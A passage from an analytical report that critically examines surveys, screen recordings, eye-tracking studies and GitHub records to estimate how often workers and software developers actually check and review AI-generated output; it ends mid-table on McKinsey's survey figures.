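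Gillespie and colleagues also found that employees who trust AI more engage with it less critically, while those with higher AI literacy engage more critically. AI literacy was the strongest predictor of critical engagement. Lee and colleagues found no such relationship for general trust in AI, only for confidence in AI on the particular task. They suggest that their task ratings already captured the effect of general trust. If so, the two studies are consistent, and trust matters mainly because it affects how confident people are in AI on a given task.

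### Worker surveys published in 2026

SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals, ran the largest general worker survey of 2026 to ask about correcting AI output. It surveyed 5,875 workers through an online panel in March and April, and did not weight the answers to match the workforce. Some questions went to only 2,030 people, all with access to AI at work. Half of workers were confident or very confident in AI's output, and 65% reported putting moderate to significant effort into reviewing and editing it. The 65% figure describes how much effort workers put into checking, but not how many outputs they leave unchecked.

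*Beyond Productivity* (2026), from Workday, which sells human resources and finance software, covers 3,200 full-time staff at companies with at least $100 million in revenue. The *AI Oversight Gap Report*, from Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder, covers 1,012 American workers. Founder Reports, a business website, asked workers about fixing work for which colleagues had relied on AI. Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026) reports a survey by Omni Calculator, which runs a website of calculators. The table also includes new results from Epoch AI's July survey of employed adults.

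| Survey | Period | What people reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHRM | March–April 2026 | Effort spent reviewing and editing AI output | 65% moderate to significant |
| Workday | November 2025 | Time spent fixing poor AI output from other people | 37% of the time AI saves |
| Resume Now | December 2025 | How often they review AI output | 40% every time, 25% most of the time |
| Epoch AI | July 2026 | How much they edit AI output, task by task | 66% of outputs used as they were or with minor edits |
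| Founder Reports | April 2026 | Having had to clean up AI-reliant work | 63% of top executives and vice presidents, 38% of staff who manage nobody |
| Allwork.Space | Published February 2026 | Verifying AI output before relying on it | Nearly nine in ten |

Resume Now's question comes closest of these to measuring a checking rate, but its headline is misleading. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026) repeated the company's claim that a third of workers rarely check AI output. That figure, 35%, combines the 18% who usually trust the output as it is with the 17% who review it only when something seems off, and who presumably read at least part of it to notice. The other 65% review AI output most of the time or every time.

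It is also unclear who answered the question about reviewing. Only 40% of the sample had used AI tools for work, yet the answers add up to 100%. If only users answered, there were about 400 of them, and the 35% amounts to 14% of all workers. If everyone answered, many of the responses came from people who had not used AI tools for work.

In August, the same trade publication carried a much more reassuring headline about another survey from the same company. *Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported that 97% of workers put human judgment first, meaning that they turn to their own judgment, a colleague or a manager before AI. The two headlines don't conflict, because someone who makes decisions that way could still paste AI's paragraphs into a report without reading them.

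Allwork.Space opens its article on the Omni Calculator survey by stating that nearly nine in ten professionals check AI's maths by hand, but the survey covered over 400 engineering professionals and students. The article later says only that they verify outputs, without specifying that they do it by hand. As a calculator company, Omni also has an obvious interest in finding that people don't trust AI with arithmetic. Its figure may still be about right for engineers, who can often test a result against a known formula.

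Epoch AI's 66% measures editing and is a share of outputs, not people, so it isn't comparable to the Melbourne study's 66%. People can edit an output without checking any facts, or check it and change nothing. Epoch AI drew its sample from a panel recruited by random postal address, so its survey is better evidence about the American workforce than surveys of people who sign up to answer questions for money.

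Editing figures also vary with the question. In Epoch AI's survey, workers used 6% of AI outputs unchanged. *Americans are among the least likely to review or edit AI-generated output*, from The Decoder, reports a survey by the consulting firm EY of over 15,000 people in 15 countries. In that survey, 14% of Americans said they fine-tune what AI produces, compared with 19% worldwide, 32% in China and India, and 12% in France. EY surveyed the general public about a year and a half before Epoch AI surveyed workers, and someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has little reason to edit the answer. People may also not consider changing two words "fine-tuning", but might report it if a survey offered "minor edits" as an option.

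### Time spent correcting AI output

SHRM's respondents estimated that AI saves them six hours a week and that they spend about four fixing what they produced with it. Workday found a lower ratio, with nearly four hours of fixing for every ten hours saved.

The two surveys count different work. SHRM asked about output that people had generated themselves. Workday asked respondents how long they spend clarifying, correcting or rewriting poor AI output "received from others", and divided this by the time they personally save with AI. If an analyst saves five hours a week and her manager spends three hours repairing her reports, Workday counts the five hours for her and the three for the manager. This is a sensible way to estimate the time lost across a whole company, if the survey covers both the people who produce the output and the people who correct it. The resulting figure doesn't show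 how much of the time workers save is spent correcting their own AI output, although the report's summary describes it as time lost to "fixing its output".

The gap may also come from what people mean by time saved. SHRM treats the six hours as the total before corrections, which means workers lose two-thirds of that time to corrections. But people who estimate how much time AI saves them may well be thinking of what is left after corrections. In that case, AI saved ten hours before corrections, and the loss is 40%, almost the same as Workday's.

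Correction time doesn't measure checking time either, because it leaves out checks that find no mistakes. If an accountant spends an hour comparing an AI summary with the ledger and finds nothing wrong, none of that hour counts as correction. Workday (2026) lists "double-checking outputs" in its press release as one of the things that absorb the gains, but its method doesn't count double-checking separately. Correction time also rises when AI makes more mistakes, so a fall could mean that the tools have improved or that people have stopped checking.

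Workday's report words its only direct figure on how closely people check AI output in two different ways. The figure covers enthusiastic users who save a lot of time with AI but also spend a lot of time fixing its output. On one page, 77% of them check AI output "with more rigor than human work". Two pages later, 77% audit it with "the same or more rigor". Someone who barely reads either colleagues' work or AI output would fit only the second description. The figure is too ambiguous to quote until Workday publishes the question it asked.

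Senior staff report more correction work. Directors and executives in SHRM's survey spent six hours a week correcting AI output and saved nine, while people who manage nobody spent three hours and saved four. The Founder Reports survey found a similar pattern for correcting colleagues' work, but its "have had to" wording again counts anyone who has done so even once. A vice president who receives work from thirty people has many more chances to correct some of it than a junior analyst who receives work from two. Top executives also made up only 3% of that survey's sample.

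### Whether people describe their checking accurately

Gillespie and colleagues warn that their figures may understate careless use, because people want to make a good impression even in an anonymous survey. The same wish would lead workers to overstate how often they verify AI output. Answers about both verifying output and relying on it unchecked therefore probably make workers look more careful than they are.

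People can also forget checks. A payroll clerk who sees at a glance that a total is far too high has checked it, but may not remember this as checking when surveyed a month later. Lee and colleagues asked about actions that show critical thinking because people find it hard to observe and report the thinking itself. They also point out that someone who uses AI output unedited may have carefully decided not to edit it. Experts are probably the most likely to underreport quick checks, since a check that takes a novice ten minutes with a reference book may take an expert a few seconds.

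As with the classifier for AI-written code, the two errors can cancel out at one true rate but not at another. If one in five people who checked an output forget that they did, and three in ten who didn't check claim that they did, a fall in the true checking rate from 60% to 20% would appear in a survey as a fall from 60% to 40%.

None of these surveys compared workers' answers with a record of what they did. SHRM came closest, though it tested knowledge of AI, not checking. It asked workers to rate their experience with AI and then gave them an eight-question test. Directors and executives were much more likely than other staff to call themselves advanced or expert, but test scores hardly differed between job levels. Experience and knowledge aren't the same thing, and eight questions can't measure either very well, but the result is still a reason to doubt that senior people describe their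 own AI habits more reliably than other staff do.

A direct test would be fairly simple to run in an office. Researchers could give workers an AI-written report with its sources attached, plant a few errors in it, and record which sources each person opened and which errors they corrected. A week later, the researchers could ask the workers how they had checked the report. Comparing the answers with the records would show how many people claimed checks they never made and how many forgot checks they did make. Quick mental checks would still be hard to detect, except when someone corrected a planted error without opening a source.

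## What software developers say and do about checking AI-written code

Researchers have looked more closely at programming than at most other work to compare what people say about checking AI output with what they do. Companies have surveyed tens of thousands of developers, and a few research groups have recorded developers' screens, tracked their eyes or collected their sessions with agents. The best-known survey figure is that 48% of developers say they always check AI code before committing it, but the other 52% may still check it some of the time.

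### Sonar's survey of 1,149 developers

The 48% comes from Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), which promotes the company's code-checking tool, SonarQube, as a way to verify AI code. In October 2025, Sonar surveyed 1,149 people online who had used AI at work in the past year and who either wrote code or managed people who did. Many of the responses came from Sonar's user forum, according to the company's *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* Members of a forum about code-checking tools probably check more than the average developer.

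The 42% estimate of AI's share of committed code, mentioned earlier, comes from the same survey, which asked how much was "generated or significantly assisted by AI tools". Respondents estimated from memory that the share was 6% two years earlier, in 2023, and expected it to reach 65% by 2027. The 42% is an average of 979 people's answers, so someone who commits ten lines a week counts as much as someone who commits a thousand. The figure also includes code that developers wrote with substantial help from AI. An online summary by Sonar leaves out the words "significantly assisted" and states that AI "accounts for 42% of committed code today".

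Sonar asked people how much they agreed with the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it". The table shows their answers and two invented sets of assumptions about how much of its AI code each group actually checks.

| Answer | Share of respondents | Code checked, careful case | Code checked, careless case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely agree | 48% | 100% | 100% |
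| Somewhat agree | 27% | 90% | 50% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 11% | 70% | 30% |
| Somewhat disagree | 11% | 50% | 10% |
| Completely disagree | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average over respondents** | | **85.5%** | **65.9%** |

Even if everyone who completely agreed was telling the truth, the average share of code checked could be anywhere from 48% to nearly 100%. It would be 48% only if everyone else checked nothing, which is hard to believe because 95% of respondents reported putting at least some effort into reviewing, testing and correcting AI output. For 59%, the effort was moderate or substantial. Compared with reviewing a colleague's code, 38% said reviewing AI code took more effort and 27% said it took less.

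Sonar didn't define "check". In a separate question, 57% said their company or team runs static analysis, which examines code without executing it, on AI-generated code. A developer who relies on such a tool could honestly claim to check everything without reading any of the code. The words "before committing" can also exclude developers who do check. Some developers commit unfinished work several times a day to save it, and read the whole change only before they open a pull request. They would have to disagree with Sonar's statement even if they check everything their colleagues see.

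### How "always check" became "don't check"

The misreading started with Sonar itself, which argues in its report that checking AI code isn't widespread because "only 48%" of developers always do it. A few lines later, the report gives the finding that 95% put effort into checking. In *The AI trust gap*, a post on Sonar's blog, Okuneva repeats the "only" and suggests that developers skip checks because reviewing AI code is hard work.

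ITPro then reported in the headline of *So much for ‘trust but verify’* that "nearly half of software developers don't check AI-generated code". Dropping "always" distorted the result much as dropping "ever" had distorted the Melbourne figure. The headline also reversed the number, since 48% is the share who always check and slightly more than half don't always check. Only 14% disagreed with Sonar's statement at all.

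ITPro also wrote that 38% gave the extra time as their reason for not checking. But Sonar had asked them to compare the effort of reviewing AI code with that of reviewing human code, and many of the 38% may think AI code takes more effort because they do review it.

The trust figure has a similar weakness. Sonar reports that 96% of developers "don't fully trust" AI code to be functionally correct, which is everyone except the 4% who completely agreed that they trust it. A developer who somewhat trusts AI code and checks most of it is behaving sensibly, and is counted in both the 96% and the 52% who don't always check. The two figures therefore need not conflict, although Sonar presents them as a contradiction.

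### Trust in the Stack Overflow and DORA surveys

Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked how much people trust the output of AI tools in their workflow. Of 14,304 respondents, 48.0% chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". This matches Sonar's 48% only by coincidence, and it doesn't show whether those respondents actually verify the output. Another 16.3% trusted AI for many tasks but not for important decisions, 16.3% trusted it only for low-risk tasks, 12.3% didn't trust it for most of their work, and 6.6% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions.

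Stack Overflow adds up the first four groups and reports that 87% have some trust in AI, "a huge increase from 31% last year". But it had changed the possible answers since the 2025 survey. The 2025 results concerned trust in AI's accuracy, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). A developer who thinks AI is often wrong but finds its mistakes easy to spot could have expressed distrust in 2025 and would count as trusting in 2026. The same developer could also be among Sonar's 96% who don't fully trust AI, so both figures could be true of the same people.

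Under a heading about how users verify AI answers, Stack Overflow reports that 93% consider it at least somewhat important for AI to cite its sources. This shows what people want, but not how many open the sources. A result in Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) comes close to measuring behaviour, with 16% saying they visit the site more often to check where an AI answer came from. The 16% would not include anyone who has always checked there. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), Stack Overflow recruits respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list. They are therefore probably more likely than other developers to use the site in this way.

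DORA is a Google research programme on how teams deliver software. In *AI is an Amplifier*, a talk on its 2025 research, Harvey (2026) treats code review as a bottleneck that engineering leaders need to get past. This is evidence about delay, but it doesn't show how carefully people check, because changes can pile up when reviewers read every line or when nobody has time to look at them.

### Screen recordings from early 2025

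The most detailed record of how developers divide their time comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues had 16 developers complete 246 tasks on large projects they knew well. They randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which could do far less on their own than current agents.

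The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by activity, in steps of about ten seconds, and analysed the 84 hours that passed their quality checks. In tasks where AI was allowed, developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, or about 11 minutes of a two-hour task. They chose not to use AI in 16.4% of those tasks, so if the tasks were of similar length, they spent closer to 11% of their time on this work in the tasks where they did use AI.

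These percentages measure checking only roughly. Cleaning up is correction, while testing and debugging had a separate label, even though running a program is often the best way to check it. The recordings also end before another developer reviews the pull request. The 9% may be badly out of date, too. When an agent writes most of the code, the developer could spend much more of their remaining time reviewing, or could start another agent instead.

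Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. A rejection is better evidence of checking than an acceptance, because it usually means someone looked at the code and didn't like it.

The developers' own account did prove wrong on one point. After the study, they estimated that AI had shortened their task times by 20%, but tasks with AI had taken 19% longer. Yet the researchers measured this slowdown mainly from times that the same developers had noted for each task. The developers' notes on particular tasks were good enough to use, but their general comparison was wrong. If checking works the same way, asking developers how they checked their last commit would be more reliable than asking whether they "always" check.

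### Eye tracking

Eye tracking can show which lines a developer reads, while a screen recording shows only which file is open. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as each reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw it without.

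Participants' eyes rested longer on a passage when it had the AI label, by up to 60% for more complex code. The distance their eyes jumped between resting points, which the researchers take as a sign of how thoroughly someone reads, hardly changed. So participants seem to have read in the same way but for longer.

This finding partly supports the 38% in Sonar's survey who find AI code more work to review. The code was identical, so the finding also suggests that some of the extra work comes from what reviewers expect. But the label may also have affected reviewers by highlighting the passage and displaying the prompt that had supposedly produced it, which 14 participants used in their review. A highlighted passage with a colleague's name and a description of the task might have held their attention just as well.

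In interviews, 20 of the 32 participants said they judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria. This is consistent with the eye tracking, since a person can apply the same criteria more slowly. The researchers planted faults in the files to make the task realistic but didn't measure how many the participants found, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time was useful. They cite earlier research in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs, and another experiment in which reviewers shifted their attention from the code to its tests when they thought a machine had written the code. The second result matters for surveys, because developers who check AI code differently could give the same answers as those who check it less.

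### What developers keep from agent sessions

Shared agent sessions cover far more work than any laboratory study. Baumann and colleagues' SWE-chat dataset, the source of the figures above on interruptions and objections, also matches what an agent wrote with what the developer committed. In the average session, agents wrote 55.3% of the committed lines. Baumann and colleagues calculate this from the code itself, so unlike Sonar's 42%, it doesn't depend on memory. But it covers early adopters of agents in 2026, and comparing the two figures doesn't show how fast the share is growing.

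Developers committed 59.4% of the code that agents produced. They deleted most of the rest, and the agents overwrote some of it. Deleted code is weak evidence of checking, since it can include test scripts that the agent needed only once.

In sessions where agents wrote at least 99% of the committed code, developers kept 65.0% of the agents' output, compared with 55.9% where both contributed. Baumann and colleagues note that the agents may have done better work in those sessions or the developers may have been less critical. They also ran a static-analysis tool on the commits. It flagged 0.47 new security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines where agents wrote nearly everything, 0.15 where both contributed and 0.12 where people wrote all the code. The higher rate could mean that people checked agents' code less carefully or that they used agents for riskier kinds of software. To separate these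 explanations, researchers would need to know how many vulnerabilities each change contained before the developer saw it.

### How little anyone has observed

| Study | Sample | What the researchers recorded | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | 16 developers, 84 hours analysed | Activity on screen | Which lines they read |
| Khojah and colleagues | 32 practitioners, four files each | Eye movements | Whether they found the faults |
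| Baumann and colleagues | Almost 18,000 sessions, over 700 repositories | Prompts, agents' actions and committed code | Reading and testing outside the session |

The third sample averages about 25 sessions per repository, and sessions from one project tend to resemble each other, so the sample is effectively smaller than its session count. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines an earlier version of the dataset with sessions that developers published through another tool, totaling 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. That adds many projects, but they still come from people willing to make their conversations with an agent public. In the laboratory, *An Eye for Trust* (2026), which is among the largest eye-tracking studies, had 37 participants fix bugs with help from a colleague or GitHub Copilot.

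None of this research tests Sonar's 48% directly, because nobody has recorded what share of their commits developers check. A study the size of METR's would also be too small to give a precise figure. If eight of 16 randomly chosen developers checked every commit, the true share among all developers could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%. A random sample as large as Sonar's would have a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, but its size wouldn't correct for people overstating how much they check.

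Cheaper recording could make larger observational studies possible. *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that uses an ordinary webcam to estimate which parts of the code a developer looks at and for how long. With enough volunteers, researchers could count the commits that contain AI code the developer never looked at, and compare that count with how much checking the same developers say they do.

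## What code repositories record about review

For millions of changes, code repositories record who responded to a pull request before somebody merged it, but they can't show what share of commits developers check. Software is unusual in leaving public records of both delegation and review. On GitHub, many coding agents mark the changes they write, colleagues discuss those changes on the same page, and anyone can read that page years later. When a lawyer has AI draft a memo, by contrast, the draft and a partner's comments on it normally stay in private files that may never mention AI.

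### How researchers find changes that AI wrote

Researchers identify agents' work by the marks it leaves. GitHub's Copilot agent works from its own account, "copilot-swe-agent[bot]", and puts its changes on branches (separate copies of the code) whose names begin with "copilot/". *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) used signals like these to find 22,932 Java repositories with at least one likely contribution from an agent. By default, Claude Code adds "Generated with Claude Code" to a pull request's description and adds a co-author line naming the model to the commits, according to Hua's *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026). The spelling of such lines varies, so *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) ignored capitalization when searching for them.

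*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) reports that Copilot and Devin open pull requests from bot accounts, whereas Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them. A search for bot accounts alone would therefore miss the last three. GitHub may also list a person as the author of a change that AI wrote, which makes it hard to say who reviewed whose work.

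Many projects leave only some of these marks. *Agentic Much?* (2026) examined 128,018 projects and found files with traces of agents in 15,467 of them. Another 12,951 had no such files but did have commits with an agent's mark. These two groups make up 22% of the projects, and a search for files alone would have missed nearly half of the projects in them. A search of commits also misses some, since it found only about 65% of the projects whose files showed agent use. If it also found 65% of the agent-using projects without such files, roughly 7,000 more projects used agents and left neither trace.

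*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), by the same researchers, gives a lower range, 15% to 19% of GitHub projects as of mid-October 2025. Both figures are now out of date. *Agentic Very Much!* (2026) found that adoption was more than twice as high among projects created after late August 2025.

Researchers usually count unmarked AI work as human. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) therefore treats its count of AI-marked commits as a lower bound. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) inspected a comparison set of supposedly human pull requests. They kept 5,574 and removed 1,044, about 16% of the set, because a username or description showed that bots or agents had created them. Any they missed make agents' and people's pull requests look more alike than they are.

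### From pull requests to a review rate

AIDev is the most widely used collection. Its first version, described in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), held 456,535 pull requests. In *AIDev*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) describe a later version with 932,791 pull requests by five agents, up to 1 August 2025. Hua reports that version 5, which runs to 31 March 2026, has 7,685,281 pull requests by six agents.

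Studies of review mostly use a much smaller part of AIDev, the only part that comes with comments, reviews and edits. It contains 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects that more than 100 GitHub users had starred, or bookmarked. OpenAI's Codex produced 21,799 of these pull requests and Claude Code produced 459, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). An average across all of them therefore mostly reflects Codex's pull requests from mid-2025.

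Researchers use each pull request's number to collect everything attached to the request. AIDev has separate tables for 39,122 comments from general discussion, 28,875 reviews with verdicts such as "approve" or "request changes", and 19,450 comments on particular lines of code. A study that uses only one of these tables can miss a review stored in another. Researchers then sort the accounts into people, AI agents and other bots, and may compare each reviewer's account with the submitter's.

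Suppose agents open 1,000 pull requests. Another person reviews 300 of them, 250 get only automated comments, and 450 have no recorded review. The review rate is 30% if only people count as reviewers and 55% if software counts too. Leaving out the 450 also gives a rate of about 55%, but this is the share of the remaining 550 that a person reviewed.

### How many changes projects merge, and how many go in unedited

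*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares 567 Claude Code pull requests from early 2025 with 567 that the same developers submitted to the same 157 projects without any sign of Claude Code. Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others. Among those merged, 54.9% of the Claude Code pull requests and 58.5% of the others contained a single commit, which the researchers take to mean that nobody revised them. This difference could be due to chance. Of all those submitted, 46% of the Claude Code pull requests and 53% of the others were merged without revision by that measure.

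A single commit is an imperfect sign that nobody edited the code, because the developer may have rewritten half of it before committing. Later commits aren't always human edits either. Of the 214 revised Claude Code pull requests, 88 had at least one later commit that named Claude as co-author. If Claude wrote all the revisions in those 88, the share merged without human edits would be 73%, not 54.9%. The content of the revisions is better evidence of checking. Nearly half of the revised pull requests included bug fixes, so a person, a test or another tool had found something wrong.

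Merge rates in more recent data are higher. Hua followed developers through several releases of Claude models in 2026 and found that 95% of the 7,829 pull requests they opened in the week before switching to a new model were merged within seven days. But almost two-thirds of those pull requests were in the developers' own repositories, where they could merge whatever they liked, so the merge rate mostly measures how often they kept what the agent wrote.

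Even in shared projects, the person who merges a change is often the one who submitted it. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that submitters merged 77.5% of the merged pull requests written by agents and 57.6% of those written by humans. In Hua's sample of 2,019 Claude Code pull requests from mid-2026, the submitter merged 95%.

### Whether another person reviewed them

Duma and colleagues counted comments on AIDev's 33,596 pull requests. They found none on 61.4%, comments only from AI agents on 22.7%, and at least one from a person on 15.9%. Their total of 39,122 comments matches AIDev's table of general discussion, which suggests that they left out review verdicts and comments on particular lines. They acknowledge that a pull request approved without comment would count as unreviewed. Russo found a formal review on 24.2% of the same pull requests, and on 39.7% a response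 from an account other than the author's, possibly a bot.

The choice of projects matters even more than these definitions. When Duma and colleagues kept only projects that also had human-written pull requests in the dataset, the share of agents' pull requests without comments fell from 61.4% to 28.9%. In those projects, people commented on 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones. Another 41% of the agents' pull requests and 35% of the human-written ones had only automated comments. The low rate of comments in the full set therefore seems to come largely from projects with little discussion. This fits Russo's estimate that differences between projects accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests stayed open.

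Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed over 2.5 million pull requests in 2,860 projects up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests by agents had no human review. By February 2026, the share was about 12%, slightly below the share for human-written ones, which had held steady at about 14%. Developers may have become more careful after an early period of merging agents' work unchecked. But the mix of projects and agents also changed over those months, and the researchers counted any pull request without an agent's mark as human-written, so the two groups may have converged partly because the human group contained more and more AI code.

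The figures change again if every project counts equally. In the average project over the whole period, 34.5% of agents' merged pull requests had no human review. To see how the two methods can give different results, suppose a large project merges 900 pull requests, 90 of them unreviewed, and a small one merges 100, 60 of them unreviewed. Pooling all the pull requests gives 15% unreviewed, while averaging the two projects' rates gives 35%.

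Agarwal and colleagues also recorded who took part in the discussion:

| People in the discussion, average project | Agents' pull requests | Human-written pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One person other than the author | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

For agents' work, "the author" here is the developer who started the agent. If that developer counts as a reviewer of the AI's code, 65.5% of agents' pull requests were reviewed by someone other than whoever wrote the code, compared with 48% of human-written ones. If the developer counts as the author, the figure for agents falls to 25.4%. The lower figure is the right measure of review by someone who didn't delegate the work, while the higher one is a reasonable measure of whether any person looked at what the AI wrote. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools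 by GitHub Projects* (2026) similarly found that, in 25,264 pull requests by agents, a single developer typically both reviewed and modified the agent's work.

In Hua's results, which look far worse, 90% of the 2,019 pull requests had no approval from another account. Hua counted only approvals, which leaves out colleagues who commented without approving. About two-thirds of what these developers submitted went to their own repositories, where there may be no colleague to ask. Agarwal and colleagues included only repositories with at least ten stars and at least one human-written pull request, which excludes many public personal experiments. Hobby programmers rarely had reviewers before AI either, so it isn't unusual for them to merge an agent's change without a second reader.

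### What an approval or an empty record says about checking

Agents' changes are often merged too quickly for anyone to have read them on GitHub. Russo reports that 57.7% of the merged pull requests in the AIDev subset were merged within six minutes of opening, while those with a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Merges within two minutes with no recorded response were about three times as common for agents as for people in the same projects.

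A developer can read a change and run the program before opening the pull request, so code that is merged quickly may still have been checked. Sonar asked developers about checking before a commit, and most of what they described would leave no trace on GitHub. But agents also make it easy to open a pull request before reading anything.

An approval has the opposite weakness, since the reviewer may have only glanced at the code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten. It split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later period. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines were also 22% less frequent in the last tenth of people's reviews than in the first.

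Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who had only learned that the code was good would approve more of it while inspecting it just as closely. But careful reviewers also write fewer comments when the code has fewer faults, and the agents may have improved, since they received updates in 2025. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general, though this is consistent with either explanation.

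Their result is also consistent with the rise in review coverage that Agarwal and colleagues found, because a project could start reviewing nearly all of its agents' pull requests while reviewers spend less effort on each one.

Some comments aren't reviews. Duma and colleagues classified 25.9% of people's comments on agents' pull requests as instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on human-written pull requests in the same projects. A person may give such an instruction after reading the code carefully or after seeing only a red warning. The study's "human review" category is also broad, and includes "thanks" and "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me").

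In the example of 1,000 pull requests, suppose that reviewers only glanced at 100 of the 300 they approved, and that submitters carefully read 400 of the other 700 before merging them. People would then have properly checked 600 changes, twice as many as the 30% review rate implies. If the submitters had read none of them, the total would be 200, but the repository's records would be the same. Specific comments on particular lines give a more reliable minimum for the number of changes checked than approvals do, because it is hard to point out a fault in a line without reading it.

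### Records from inside a company

Many public projects have only one developer, so they are a poor guide to companies where several engineers work on the same code. The most detailed company study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company gave the researchers access to its records but took no part in the analysis. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

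The company labels pull requests that it attributes to AI, and the labelled share rose from almost nothing to about 90%. Internal records don't fully solve the detection problem. Of 113 developers with no recorded use of Cursor or Claude Code, 36 submitted at least one pull request with the AI label. Those 36 may have used other tools, or the label may sometimes be wrong, since the researchers don't know how the company applies it.

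| Share of all pull requests | At the start | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Many pull requests received both human and automated review. The decline in human review came almost entirely from reviews with written comments. He and colleagues call these reviews substantive, although a written comment can be trivial, and a reviewer can read the code carefully and approve it without commenting.

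People at the company still reviewed more code than before. The company handled 3.1 times as many pull requests in April 2026 as in an average month in early 2025, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. If people reviewed 89 of every 100 pull requests in early 2025, they reviewed about 211 of the corresponding 310 in April 2026. The number without human review therefore grew ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The company coped partly by sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

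After the target took effect, pull requests with the AI label were about as likely to get a human review as the same developer's other pull requests that month. Adjusted for their larger size, they received about 9% more comments from people and took about 20% longer from first review to merge, but they didn't go through more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), however, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

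The drop in human review had no visible effect on He and colleagues' crude measures of quality. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly as a share of pull requests, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-labelled change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Automated reviewers may have caught the faults that people no longer looked for. Faults may also have got through that nobody had found by April, and these would not be counted as reverts until someone noticed them and decided to undo the change.

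## What companies require and report about reviewing AI output

The software company that He and colleagues studied could look up how many of its pull requests a person had reviewed. Most office work leaves no comparable record, so surveys ask someone at each company to describe its rules or estimate how much AI output its staff review. The best-known estimate comes from a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, in which 27% of respondents whose organisations use generative AI said that employees review all the AI's output before use.

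### Policies, rules, reviews and estimates

Suppose an insurer has AI draft 1,000 letters a month. Its AI policy lists the tools that staff may use and the customer data they may not enter. A separate rule requires someone to read every letter about a claim before it goes out. Staff read 450 of the 600 claim letters. They also read 100 of the other 400, though no rule requires it. The head of customer service estimates that staff read 80% of all the letters, assuming that everyone follows the rule and that most people read the other letters too.

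| What a survey could ask | The insurer's answer |
|---|---|
| Does the company have an AI policy? | Yes |
| How much AI output must someone review? | 60% |
| How much does someone review? | 55% |
| How much does a manager think someone reviews? | 80% |

The total share of output reviewed is *qk* + (1 − *q*)*v*, where *q* is the share of output that the rule covers, *k* is the share of covered output that staff review, and *v* is the share of uncovered output that they review anyway. For the insurer, that is 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 25%, or 55%. A company with no rule would reach the same total if its staff chose to read 55% of the letters, while a company whose rule covered every letter would reach only 50% if staff followed it half the time.

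A rule is therefore weak evidence of how much review happens unless we also know how well people follow it. Some employees in the Melbourne–KPMG study admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policy, so we can't assume that everyone complies. Software can make a rule harder to ignore. For example, GitHub can block a merge that lacks a required approval, but it can't ensure that the reviewer reads the change.

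### McKinsey's survey of July 2024

The 27% figure appeared in *The state of AI* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025) in March 2025, but McKinsey collected the answers between 16 and 31 July 2024. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated the figure on his blog in August 2025, over a year after the survey. The data are now more than two years old and predate most of the growth in agents.

The question offered six bands for the share of generative AI output that employees review before use:

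| Share of output reviewed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 30% |
| 21–40% | 13% |
| 41–60% | 12% |
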